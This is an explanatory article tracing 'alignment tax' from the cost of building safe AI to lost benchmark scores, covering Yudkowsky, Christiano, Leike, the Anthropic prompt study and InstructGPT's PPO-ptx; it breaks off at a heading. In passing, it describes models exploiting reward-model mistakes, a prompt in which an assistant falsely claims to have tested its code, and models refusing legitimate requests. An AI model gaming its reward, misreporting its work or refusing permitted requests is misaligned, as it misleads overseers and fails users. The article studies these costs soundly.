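# How "alignment tax" changed from the cost of building safe AI to lost benchmark scores

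## What are the two meanings of "alignment tax"?

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), an alignment tax is what developers spend or lose by making an AI system aligned, which roughly means getting it to do what people want. The earliest quotation in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* comes from a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

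Researchers now use "alignment tax" for two quantities. The *competitive cost* is everything a developer gives up, in time, money or performance, by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. The *benchmark regression* is the fall in a model's score on a standard test after training meant to align it. These labels are not standard, and most authors just write "alignment tax" for either quantity. Wiktionary gives a single definition, a cost to an AI's capabilities, and lists quotations of both kinds under it.

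### From base model to assistant

Understanding the benchmark regression requires knowing how companies build chatbots. Development starts with pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. This stage takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but has been trained only to continue text.

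*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

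This further training is called post-training, and most of it is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In the simplest kind, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer. The assistant then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant to raise its scores. Lambert points out that the score is at best a stand-in for what people want, so developers have to restrain the training.

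A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them, so anyone can use it to compare models. GSM8K has school math word problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and TruthfulQA has questions that can lead a model to repeat common falsehoods.

### Two uses of "aligned"

The word "aligned" also has more than one meaning. In writing on AI risk, it often refers to a system's motives, meaning that the system is trying to do what its operator wants. A system that misunderstands a request, or lacks the skill to carry it out, can still be aligned in this sense.

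People who train chatbots tend to define "alignment" by behaviour. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, wanted models to act on the user's intention, which they took to include following explicit instructions, staying truthful and avoiding harm. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, define an aligned AI as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless".

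How alignment is defined affects what can count as an alignment tax. If alignment is a matter of motives, extra knowledge and skill do not make a system more aligned, but a developer might have to sacrifice some of them to align it. If alignment includes following instructions well, then part of it is already a skill that customers pay for, and the same training run can make a product more valuable in that respect while making it worse in others.

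### The competitive cost

The wiki on LessWrong, a web forum that has long covered AI risk, defines the alignment tax as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, "relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative". This cost includes developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. The revision history of the entry, *Alignment Tax*, contains an earlier, shorter version that an editor copied from the Effective Altruism Forum. That version mentions only an "additional cost" and doesn't list what the cost consists of. The entry also gives "safety tax" as a synonym, but some papers since 2025 use that phrase more narrowly, for a loss of reasoning ability through safety training.

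Other writers divide the cost in much the same way. The blog essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* lists precautions that might delay deployment, make a project more expensive or decrease performance. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had already divided competitiveness into performance, cost and date. Kokotajlo worried that unaligned systems would outcompete aligned ones, which they can do on any of the three.

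This quantity is hard to measure for two reasons. Its parts come in different units (months, dollars, quality of work), so calculating a single total requires deciding what a month is worth. The unaligned baseline may also not exist, because the developer may have chosen not to build it. Someone then has to estimate how long it would have taken to build, what it would have cost and how well it would have worked.

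### The benchmark regression

The later meaning comes with a recipe. Take a named test X, run the base model on it, run the fine-tuned model on it, and subtract:

$$R_X = S_X(\text{base}) - S_X(\text{fine-tuned})$$

Here $S_X$ is the score on test X, and a positive $R_X$ is a loss. "Regression" means a step backwards here, not the statistical method. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives a typical definition in words, in which people prefer the model's answers more than before but its results on other language tasks get worse. The definition no longer includes time or money.

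Results reported in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) show what such a measurement looks like. The experimenters scored two openly available models on four tests, once with their alignment method at a strength of 0 and once at a strength of 2.0. CMMLU is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU. Subtracting the later score from the earlier one gives these regressions, in points:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
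|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.23 | 2.08 |
| CMMLU | −0.48 | 1.35 |
| GSM8K | 2.27 | 16.72 |
| TruthfulQA | −6.78 | −4.68 |

The experimenters call the loss of reasoning ability slight, which fits most of the table but hardly fits Qwen's fall from 82.2 to 65.5 on mathematics problems. Both models improved on TruthfulQA, and the experimenters suggest this was probably because their reward signal favoured honesty. In this sense of the term, a model has a separate alignment tax for each test, some of which may be negative, and any overall figure depends on which tests are averaged.

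The starting point varies from study to study as well. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), the comparison begins with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on conversations, so only the RLHF stage counts. The full difference splits into two steps:

$$S(\text{base}) - S(\text{RLHF}) = [S(\text{base}) - S(\text{SFT})] + [S(\text{SFT}) - S(\text{RLHF})]$$

SFT stands for the model after supervised fine-tuning. An experiment that starts there measures only the second bracket and leaves out whatever the model gained or lost in the first. Two papers can therefore report different alignment taxes for the same finished model without either being wrong.

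### How one fits inside the other

A drop in test scores can be one part of the competitive cost. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind the paper by Ouyang and colleagues, divides the total into performance taxes, development taxes (researchers' time, computing, pay for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes (the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one). There is a performance tax on a capability if the more aligned model performs worse at it than the unaligned model. Developers have usually measured this tax by the benchmark points lost after fine-tuning.

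The benchmark regression therefore measures only one of the three parts, and measures it incompletely. A model that refuses legitimate requests performs worse for the people who make them, even if no standard test includes such requests.

Leike also proposes a way to convert lost points into money. If raising the aligned model's score from Z′ back to Z takes T percent more computing each time someone uses the model, the tax is T percent. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one needs twice the computing, so the tax is 100 percent. (He gives the tax for a second case, four answers on a tenth of all tasks, as 40 percent. By his own rule it should be 30, since the model would have produced the first of the four answers anyway.) Once the loss is expressed this way, a developer can add it to salaries and computing bills.

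The benchmark loss equals the performance part of the competitive cost only when both are measured against the same baseline. Leike's baseline is the unaligned pretrained model. But a raw base model would compete poorly as a product, and he notes that such models are hard to use because they aren't trying to help anyone. A more realistic unaligned alternative is often a model fine-tuned heavily for usefulness and very little for safety. In that case, the performance part of the competitive cost is the alternative's score minus the aligned model's score. A published regression against the base model could then overstate or understate this difference.

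### No tax and max tax

LessWrong's entry describes two extremes of the competitive cost. Under "No Tax", a developer loses no performance by aligning the system and so has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. Under "Max Tax", aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so the developer must choose between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. The editors expect real cases to fall in between.

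The editors count time and computing among the costs, but then describe both No Tax and Max Tax in terms of performance alone. An aligned system that performs as well as its unaligned counterpart but arrives two years later would fit their description of No Tax. The developer would still have an obvious reason to deploy the unaligned system in the meantime, so the conclusion does not follow. AISafety.info's *What is an alignment tax?*, an introductory article with nearly the same wording, avoids this problem by defining No Tax as losing nothing at all. Max Tax there means that an aligned system would take forever to develop, require infinite computing or be completely useless, any of which would make alignment impossible in practice.

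Both meanings treat zero as the best possible tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, questions that assumption.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a company's base model scores 70 on a test. After the company fine-tunes the model for alignment, it scores 72. Before release, the company then spends six months on safety testing that it would have skipped for an unaligned version.

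The model scored 70 before alignment training and 72 after it, so the benchmark regression is 70 − 72 = −2 points, and the alignment tax in this sense is negative.

Measured as a competitive cost, the tax includes half a year of pay for a team of testers and a half-year delay in reaching the market. Some customers would have bought the unaligned version on the first day, and the company has lost their money for the whole period. Leike counts each such day as a commercial opportunity cost. Rivals may also have released something better in the meantime. Two extra points on a test offset a little of this, but unless buyers care a great deal about that test, the tax in this meaning is large.

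Both results are correct, and they describe the same model. The six-month delay does not affect the score because testing a model does not by itself change it. The delay counts toward the competitive cost only because the company would otherwise have skipped those months of testing. Testing that it would have done for any product, aligned or not, does not count.

### The questions that follow

The double meaning raises both historical and technical questions. What did early writers on AI risk mean by the term, and how did it come to mean lower test scores in papers such as the one on InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following models? Why would training a model to be more helpful or more careful make it worse at translation or reading comprehension, and can developers avoid the loss? Does safety training in particular damage a model's reasoning? Can an alignment tax be negative, and if so,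 in which meaning? How much of the cost of safety is missing from test scores, and do AI companies actually bear that cost?

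## What did the term mean in early writing on AI risk?

The argument behind the term is more than two years older than the first known use of the phrase. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* that a careful project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's, would take much longer than a careless one. He published the article in February 2017 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles.

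### At least 50 percent longer

Yudkowsky was writing for people who accepted the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, but who doubted that alignment would slow a project down much. He compared two projects with similar computing power and the same ideas about how to make AI capable. One builds an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but staying careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent. The other builds an unaligned superintelligence and takes every possible shortcut. He claimed that the first project would ordinarily need at least 50 percent more serial time or two more years, whichever is less.

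Serial time is the time taken by steps that have to happen one after another, so hiring more people doesn't shorten it. If the careless project takes T years, the claim in symbols is:

$$T_{\text{aligned}} - T \ge \min(0.5\,T,\ 2)$$

If a careless project took one year, alignment would have to add at least six months for the claim to hold. The two limits are equal for a four-year project, and for anything longer a two-year delay is enough. For a ten-year project, the claim would hold if alignment made it only 20 percent longer.

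The careful project in this comparison may still have almost a 75 percent chance of failing, so a team that wanted a 90 percent chance of success would presumably need more time. The careless project skips every precaution, which few companies would do. The careful project's delay would be shorter if it were compared with a company that tests its products in the usual way.

Some of the delay comes from extra work. According to the Arbital article, an aligned system needs additional parts, and programmers must enforce some safety properties across the whole system. Tests take longer and go deeper, and more people have to approve each change. The careful team also has to reject some fast solutions. It might refuse to rent servers from Amazon, for example, because it doesn't trust Amazon with its code and wants to keep the AI away from the internet. It might avoid a huge neural network where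 people need to see how the system reaches a decision.

The careful team also gives up some help from the AI itself. The team can let the system optimise only those parts of itself that are small enough to be relatively safe, so its programmers must write what the other team gets by letting its system improve itself further.

Human review can become a bottleneck too. If a person has to review every major event in the system, faster computers stop helping once the reviewers are at capacity. For example, before the system does something important, the team might talk with it at length about what it expects to happen, while other programmers slow it down to inspect its internal reasoning.

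Yudkowsky argues more generally that nobody knows in advance which part of a new system will fail. The space shuttle's weak point was a set of rubber seals called O-rings, but engineers who didn't know that would have had to strengthen every part. Anyone with a concrete plan for alignment would therefore have a list of costly precautions, even if it differed from his.

Several items on his list cost money or reduce performance, as well as taking time. A team that won't rent servers has to buy them, and a system that waits for a human reviewer stays slow after its release. But in the claim itself, he counts only calendar time.

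### Rockets, surgeons and secure software

Nobody had built an AGI in 2017, so Yudkowsky drew evidence from other kinds of engineering. He listed six demands a project might face, including safety of any kind, robust behaviour in situations that nobody can test beforehand, and reliable avoidance of a single catastrophic failure. He thought any one of them normally adds at least 50 percent to development time, and a project facing two or more would be unusually lucky to avoid such a delay.

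His examples include NASA, which wrote almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line. The makers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, kept their code smaller than large Linux projects and probably spent well over 50 percent more time on each function. He suggests that surgery on people takes at least 50 percent longer than equally complex surgery on large plants would if surgeons were allowed to kill a tenth of the plants.

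These examples are impressions, as Yudkowsky more or less admits by calling them analogies that seem obvious to him. They also measure different things. The NASA figure is money per line of code, but an organisation can sometimes spend money to save time by having many people check different parts at once, so a hundredfold cost could come with a fairly short delay. Other examples compare two different products. A nuclear power plant is harder to build than a coal plant for reasons besides the risk of a meltdown, whereas the claim about AGI requires comparing careful and careless versions of the same thing. The OpenBSD and surgeon examples come closer to that.

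According to the Arbital article, most of a rocket's cost goes into keeping it from exploding. This example is more awkward because a rocket that explodes on the way up doesn't reach orbit, so even a builder who cared nothing about safety would have to pay most of that cost. Similarly, the corner-cutting AGI project can't skip some of the work, because it also needs a system that runs. The difference between the two projects includes only the precautions that the corner-cutting one could skip and still achieve its goal.

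The article also contrasts an amateur's encryption system with the effort professional cryptographers put into a secure one. This example can support the opposite conclusion too. Experts may need years to develop a secure method, but once they publish it, other programmers can add it to their products with little extra work. Yudkowsky gives his two projects equal knowledge of how to make AI capable, but he doesn't specify how much alignment research they inherit. If others had already done most of that research, the delay could be much shorter.

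The analogies support the existence of a delay better than they support any particular length. That may be enough for his purpose, since he regards 50 percent as a low threshold. In a comment on the Arbital article, he doubts any experienced software manager would believe that building such a system safely takes only 1.5 times as long as cutting all the corners.

He also cites people's tendency to underestimate projects. In an experiment he recalls, students gave practically the same forecasts for the best case and the average case, and the real outcome was usually slightly worse than their worst-case forecast. But this bias affects the careless project too, and if people underestimate both projects by the same proportion, their estimate of the ratio of the two is still right. The experiment supports his claim only if people underestimate alignment work by a larger proportion than other work.

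### The first known use of the phrase

Yudkowsky doesn't use the word "tax" in the article. His closest term is "premium", which he uses for the extra cost of making hospital equipment safe.

Christiano described a similar idea in *Scalable AI control*, an undated essay on Arbital. He worried that AI systems could turn out better at pursuing other goals than at serving human values, and he wanted to make that gap as small as possible. The gap could arise because developers might become especially good at building systems that pursue simple objectives, or objectives defined directly by the system's experiences, as in reinforcement learning. If human values don't fit either form, the best systems may end up pursuing a rough substitute for what people want. He wrote that no such gap seemed to exist yet.

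The earliest known use of the phrase "alignment tax" is in Christiano's 2019 talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. In the passage that Wiktionary quotes, he describes a possible tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent or intelligent. He calls the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

Christiano credited Yudkowsky, but it is unclear whether he took the phrase from Yudkowsky or only the idea. The 2017 article suggests he took only the idea, though Yudkowsky may have used the phrase in conversation. A dictionary's earliest quotation is also only the earliest its editors have found. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the alignment tax lists nothing older than the 2017 article as further reading.

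Christiano posted a video of the talk, his slides and an overview diagram in *AI alignment landscape* in October 2019. Some writers date the talk to 2020 because a published version, *Current work in AI alignment*, followed in April of that year.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, explained the term in two slightly different ways. In a comment under Christiano's post, he called it the "extra technical cost for safety". In the Alignment Newsletter in April 2020, he described it as the cost of insisting that we deploy only aligned AI. The second description is broader because it includes whatever a company loses while it waits for an aligned system to deploy.

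### Why the tax applies to alignment and not competence

Christiano's diagram divides the problem of making AI go well into three parts: making AI competent, making it aligned, and coping with its effects on the world. The alignment tax belongs only to the second part. He uses "aligned" to describe a system's motives and, as the Alignment Newsletter explains, counts many other problems as matters of competence, including understanding humans well and most work on reliability and robustness.

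One reason is that a developer has to pay for competence anyway. Suppose an assistant books a flight to the wrong city because it misread the request. Its developer will want to fix the fault whether or not it cares about AI risk. The repair is not an extra cost, because the unaligned alternative needs it too. If the assistant instead understood the request but booked a more expensive flight because its training rewarded it for sales, the developer might be happy to leave it alone.

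In his comment on Christiano's post, Shah gives a different reason for focusing on alignment. He hopes that a system with the right motives would check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, which would make its other weaknesses less dangerous. He adds that developers may still need verification, transparency and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to make the system fail) to ensure that those motives hold up under pressure. Whether a technique counts as part of the tax or as ordinary engineering can therefore depend on what a project uses it for.

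This boundary also separates Christiano's tax from the delay that Yudkowsky had described. The Arbital article includes robust behaviour in new situations among its requirements, and Christiano would class much of the work on that as competence. The two ideas overlap a great deal, but they don't include all the same work.

Shah supposed that Christiano's diagram showed no tax for coping with AI's effects only because it lacked space. He expected coping with those effects to take extra work too, though perhaps not technical work.

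### Paying the tax or reducing it

People can respond to an alignment tax by making developers willing and able to bear it, or by trying to reduce it.

Getting developers to pay the alignment tax is mostly a matter of persuasion and coordination. The Alignment Newsletter mentions convincing important actors to care about alignment, and adopting agreements that make it easier for them to pay the tax together. Its example is the OpenAI Charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Such a promise leaves the tax itself unchanged but makes delay less risky for the leading project, which no longer has to fear that OpenAI will overtake it while it takes precautions.

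Coordination can be useful for more than paying the tax. In his comment on Christiano's post, Shah mentions the debate over whether to publish GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. The debate gave researchers a chance to develop ways of detecting machine-written text, and also to coordinate on when not to release a model. Detection helps society to cope with AI, while holding back a model means accepting a cost for safety. (Shah attaches these two labels the other way round, which looks like a slip.)

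Reducing the tax is technical work, and the Alignment Newsletter describes two ways to do it. Researchers can make the methods they already know how to align more competent, or they can find a way to align the methods that work best. Christiano works on the second. He wants to find a way to transform a whole class of methods, such as deep reinforcement learning, so that any improvement to the ordinary version automatically improves the aligned version too.

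Some invented numbers show why a transformation that aligns any method would be valuable. Suppose the best ordinary method scores 100 on some measure of usefulness, and a separate method that people know how to align scores 60. Further research might raise the second method to 80, but if the ordinary one has reached 120 by then, the gap is still 40. If researchers instead found a transformation that aligns any method and reduces its usefulness by a tenth, the aligned version would score 90 when the ordinary one scored 100, and 108 when the ordinary one scored 120, with no new alignment research in between. The difficulty is finding a transformation that keeps working as the methods become more capable.

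The two responses also help each other. Technical progress reduces the goodwill that coordination requires, because an agreement to accept a 10 percent loss is easier to keep than one to accept a 40 percent loss.

### Why a careful developer might lose

Early writers worried about the size of the tax because of competition. If two developers have equal skill and resources but only one works on alignment, the careful developer will finish later, or have a weaker or more expensive system to offer. If being first or best brings customers, money or power, the careless developer gets them. The careful developer can foresee this and so has a reason to drop some precautions, even if both developers would prefer that everyone took them.

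Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of such a race. They assumed that the first AI would be very powerful, which gives every team an incentive to finish first, even if that means skimping on safety. They worked out the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of precaution. In the model, more teams and greater enmity between them increase the risk of disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, extra information also increases the risk.

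A careful team can make up for the tax with a head start, as long as its lead is longer than the delay alignment adds to its work. According to *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list written in July 2017, humanity needs a highly safety-conscious group that can expect to be more than a year ahead of everyone else. The group would also have to keep its work secret to protect its technical lead. By Yudkowsky's formula, the minimum delay is one year on a project that takes a careless team two years. The minimum rises for longer projects, up to two years, and the team would need a longer lead if the true delay exceeded that minimum.

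The argument assumes that the careless developer gains more from speed than it loses by having an unaligned system. If the system quickly harms its owner, or customers refuse to buy it, carelessness gives the developer no advantage. The worry is more serious when the harm falls mainly on other people, or when nobody notices the problem until the race is over.

### Performance, cost and date

Whether a careful developer loses also depends on what kind of competition it is in. This is where the three kinds of competitiveness that Kokotajlo distinguished in March 2020 are useful. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or run, and date-competitive if its developer can create it as early as the others or not much later. (Leike's later division of the tax into three parts is close to this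 one.)

In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a single AI system improves so quickly that whoever builds it first gains a decisive advantage. A rival project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if that system is twice as capable and half the price. In another, AGI systems spread through the economy over several decades. The most popular designs shape the future, so performance and cost matter, and an early start makes little difference. In a third, powerful factions scheme against each other for almost ten years. The quality of their AI advisers decides the outcome, and price matters much less.

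The same alignment method can therefore have a manageable alignment tax in one scenario and a prohibitive one in another. Kokotajlo rated three proposals to illustrate this, though he called the ratings "mere hot takes". Value learning trains the best available systems to have human values. Iterated distillation and amplification, an approach associated with Christiano, trains systems to imitate humans and then scales them up while trying to keep them aligned. Impact regularisation changes a system's design so that it avoids large effects on the world.

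| Proposal | Performance | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning | very competitive | fairly competitive | not very competitive |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | less competitive | less competitive | reasonably competitive |
| Impact regularisation | depends on the task | competitive | fairly competitive |

Value learning does well on performance, but Kokotajlo expected it to take longer to get right, a delay that would be fatal in the first scenario but acceptable in the second. An impact-regularised AI, which avoids large effects, may be good enough for ordinary business, but it would be a poor adviser to a world leader, whose decisions are supposed to have large effects.

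A fall in test scores after fine-tuning covers only part of the performance column. Performance in Kokotajlo's sense also includes how fast a system works and what many copies of it can achieve together. In his first scenario, the system that arrives 100 days late would probably beat its rival on every test.

He never uses the word "tax" in the essay, but he looked at how people on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, used the word "competitive". After a brief search, he had the impression that they usually meant performance, sometimes cost and sometimes both. Many writers on AI risk were thus already thinking mainly about performance in early 2020, before anyone had measured an alignment tax on a chatbot.

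## How did it become a name for lower benchmark scores?

Two papers measured the alignment tax of language models, one by Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic in December 2021 and one by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI in March 2022. Both groups compared a model's test scores with and without an alignment method and called a drop in scores a tax.

Christiano and Leike, who had used the term more broadly, both co-wrote the OpenAI paper. The Anthropic paper thanks both men, and its first author, Amanda Askell, also worked on the OpenAI paper. Both groups put the word in quotation marks when they introduced it, and neither cited anyone for it.

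### A prompt of fourteen conversations

The alignment method that Anthropic tested for a tax was mostly a long prompt, which Askell and colleagues placed before each task they gave the model. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. A language model tends to continue in the style of what it has just read, so it usually behaves like the same assistant in the next conversation. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt in an ad hoc way, before the group had made any tests. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing to help with something dangerous.

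A prompt doesn't change the network, so the unaligned baseline is the same model without the prompt, and researchers can measure its performance instead of guessing. The tax on a test is the score without the prompt minus the score with it.

The researchers compared models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). For the two programming tests, they used versions with extra training on Python code.

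| Test | Task | Smaller models with the prompt | 13 and 52 billion parameters with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Write a Python function from a description | Worse | Better |
| QuixBugs | Also writing functions, adapted from a set of programming challenges | Worse | Better |
| Lambada | Predict the last word of a passage | Slightly worse | Slightly worse |

Askell and colleagues suggest that the prompt confused the smaller models. They titled this section "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" because the larger models scored higher on programming with the prompt than without it.

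In the run with the prompt, the researchers also turned each test question into a dialogue. In the programming tests, a person asks for help with a function and the assistant provides it, adding, "I've tested this function myself so I know that it's correct". The assistant hadn't tested anything, so this is an odd line for a model that is supposed to be honest. The line may also have encouraged the larger models to write better code. The published comparison can't separate the line's effect from that of the 14 conversations.

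The same problem affects Lambada. The official version of the test is all in lower case and has strange spacing around the punctuation, and other researchers have used tidier versions. Askell and colleagues tried three formats and found that the choice of format changed scores much more than the prompt did. They thought this sensitivity might itself count as an alignment problem, but the prompt did nothing to reduce it. The run with the prompt also presented the passage as a story that the assistant was drafting for someone. If layout matters so much, some of the small Lambada tax could come from presenting the passage this way.

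### What the prompt cost apart from scores

Prompting had other drawbacks that these researchers described but did not count as a tax. Their models could read 8,192 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of one). When they used the prompt to generate training data, it took up roughly four-fifths of that space, leaving only about 1,500 tokens. It also used computing power and memory whenever the model ran. For a customer with a long document to summarise, the lost space could matter far more than a slightly lower score on Lambada.

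Askell and colleagues had a remedy, which they called context distillation. They trained a model to make the same predictions without the prompt as the original made with it, by minimising:

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here C is the prompt, X is other text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model being trained. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of predictions differ and is zero when they are identical.

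Distillation frees the space the prompt takes up when the model runs, but adds a round of training to the model's development. It also didn't remove the small loss on Lambada. In blind comparisons, contractors preferred the prompted model's answers to the distilled model's about 53 percent of the time.

The researchers warned that a small tax from such a mild method "does not mean that more intensive alignment interventions will incur no cost". Anthropic went on to test RLHF in 2022, but OpenAI published its own results first.

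### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues started from three versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's base model, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors and trained each version in three steps.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning on contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which the contractors had written themselves.

To train the reward model in the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Nine answers can be paired in 36 ways, so a single ranking supplied many comparisons. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the difference between two scores determines how likely a contractor is to prefer the first answer:

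$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance. A lead of one point means about 73 percent, and a lead of three points about 95 percent.

The third step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 different prompts from customers, using an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). No person wrote or ranked answers in this step.

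The training worked very well by the standard the team cared about most, which was whether contractors preferred the model's answers. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the largest GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

### The scores that fell

The team also ran the models on public datasets that researchers use to test language skills. SQuAD and DROP have questions about a passage, and those in DROP often require counting or comparing numbers. HellaSwag asks which of several endings makes sense, and the fourth test is translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues ran each test in two ways, with a few solved examples in the prompt ("few-shot") and with none ("zero-shot"). These are the scores for the versions with 175 billion parameters:

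| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuAD, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
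| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The HellaSwag scores are percentages of correct choices. The other scores measure how closely the model's words match a reference answer or translation, so a one-point difference doesn't mean the same thing on every test.

The PPO column shows the result of the three steps as described so far. With solved examples in the prompt, the model lost almost 18 points on SQuAD, more than 13 on translation, 7.5 on DROP and about 3 on HellaSwag. The OpenAI team called this loss an alignment tax.

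Anthropic's largest models had fared best, but here the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, lost the most. In the few-shot tests, it lost more points than either smaller version on all four datasets, and a larger share of its original score. On SQuAD, the smaller versions each lost 10 or 11 points. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially since the middle one lost the least, but the contrast with Anthropic's results is a reason not to assume that larger models avoid the tax regardless of the method.

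Some of the loss seems to come from the first step, supervised fine-tuning. That step alone lowered the zero-shot DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8, and the score after PPO was only 2.7 points lower still. The comparison is imperfect because PPO started from a different supervised model than the one in the table, which Ouyang and colleagues had trained more briefly and with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in.

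Other scores rose. On RTE, a test of whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a passage, PPO improved the few-shot result from 61.4 to 71.1 percent. The largest models also gave truthful and informative answers more often on TruthfulQA. The OpenAI team reported the TruthfulQA improvement as a success of alignment and used the word "tax" only for tests on which the model did worse. Averaging all the tests would have produced a smaller tax.

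### Mixing the old training back in

The last column of the table shows the team's remedy. PPO-ptx combines reinforcement learning with more of the text prediction that GPT-3 had done in pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues adjusted the model to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$E_{(x,y)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{z}\left[\log \pi^{RL}(z)\right]$$

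E means an average. The first is over customers' prompts x and the model's own answers y, and the second is over passages z from GPT-3's training text. $\pi^{RL}$ gives the probabilities that the model in training assigns to text, and $\pi^{SFT}$ gives those assigned by the supervised model it started from.

The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score. On its own, it would push the model toward any answer that scores well, including strange ones that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

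The second term is the KL penalty, which discourages the new model from drifting away from the starting model. If both models are equally likely to give an answer, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. If the new model is 100 times as likely to give it, the natural logarithm is about 4.6. The team set β to 0.02, so the penalty is about 0.09 points, and a reward increase of 0.1 points would outweigh it.

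The third term is new in PPO-ptx. It rises when the model assigns a higher probability to passages from its original training text, so the model keeps training on its original task while it learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The team set the term's weight, γ, to 27.8 and used eight of these passages for every answer in the reinforcement learning. Plain PPO is the same formula with γ set to zero.

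### Why a larger penalty did not do the same job

A simpler remedy would be to increase β. If the problem is that the model has drifted, a larger penalty for drifting should keep it closer to where it started.

Ouyang and colleagues tried this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They removed the third term and raised β in stages to 2.0, 100 times its usual value. Scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell a great deal. The fall in reward is unsurprising because hardly any improvement would outweigh the larger penalty. With β at 2.0, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses about 9 points, while a lead of 3 points is enough to win 95 percent of comparisons.

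The regressions remained even though the team penalized drift from GPT-3 itself in these experiments. Supervised fine-tuning had already lowered some scores, so a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model might have preserved those losses.

A likely explanation is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts. More than 96 percent of the team's data was in English, and most of the requests were for some kind of writing. A model could stay close to GPT-3 on such requests and still change a lot in how it translates French. The old training text covers much more ground. The OpenAI team itself concluded only that the text was critical to fixing the regressions. (Why fine-tuning makes a network lose earlier skills at all is a larger question.)

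By contrast, a γ of 20 or more recovered the losses on SQuAD and DROP in the small model, with little reduction in reward. The team had used those two datasets to compare values of γ, so those results may make the remedy look slightly better than it is. Translation is a more independent check, and the largest model regained about 10 of the 13 points it had lost there in the few-shot test.

### The losses that remained

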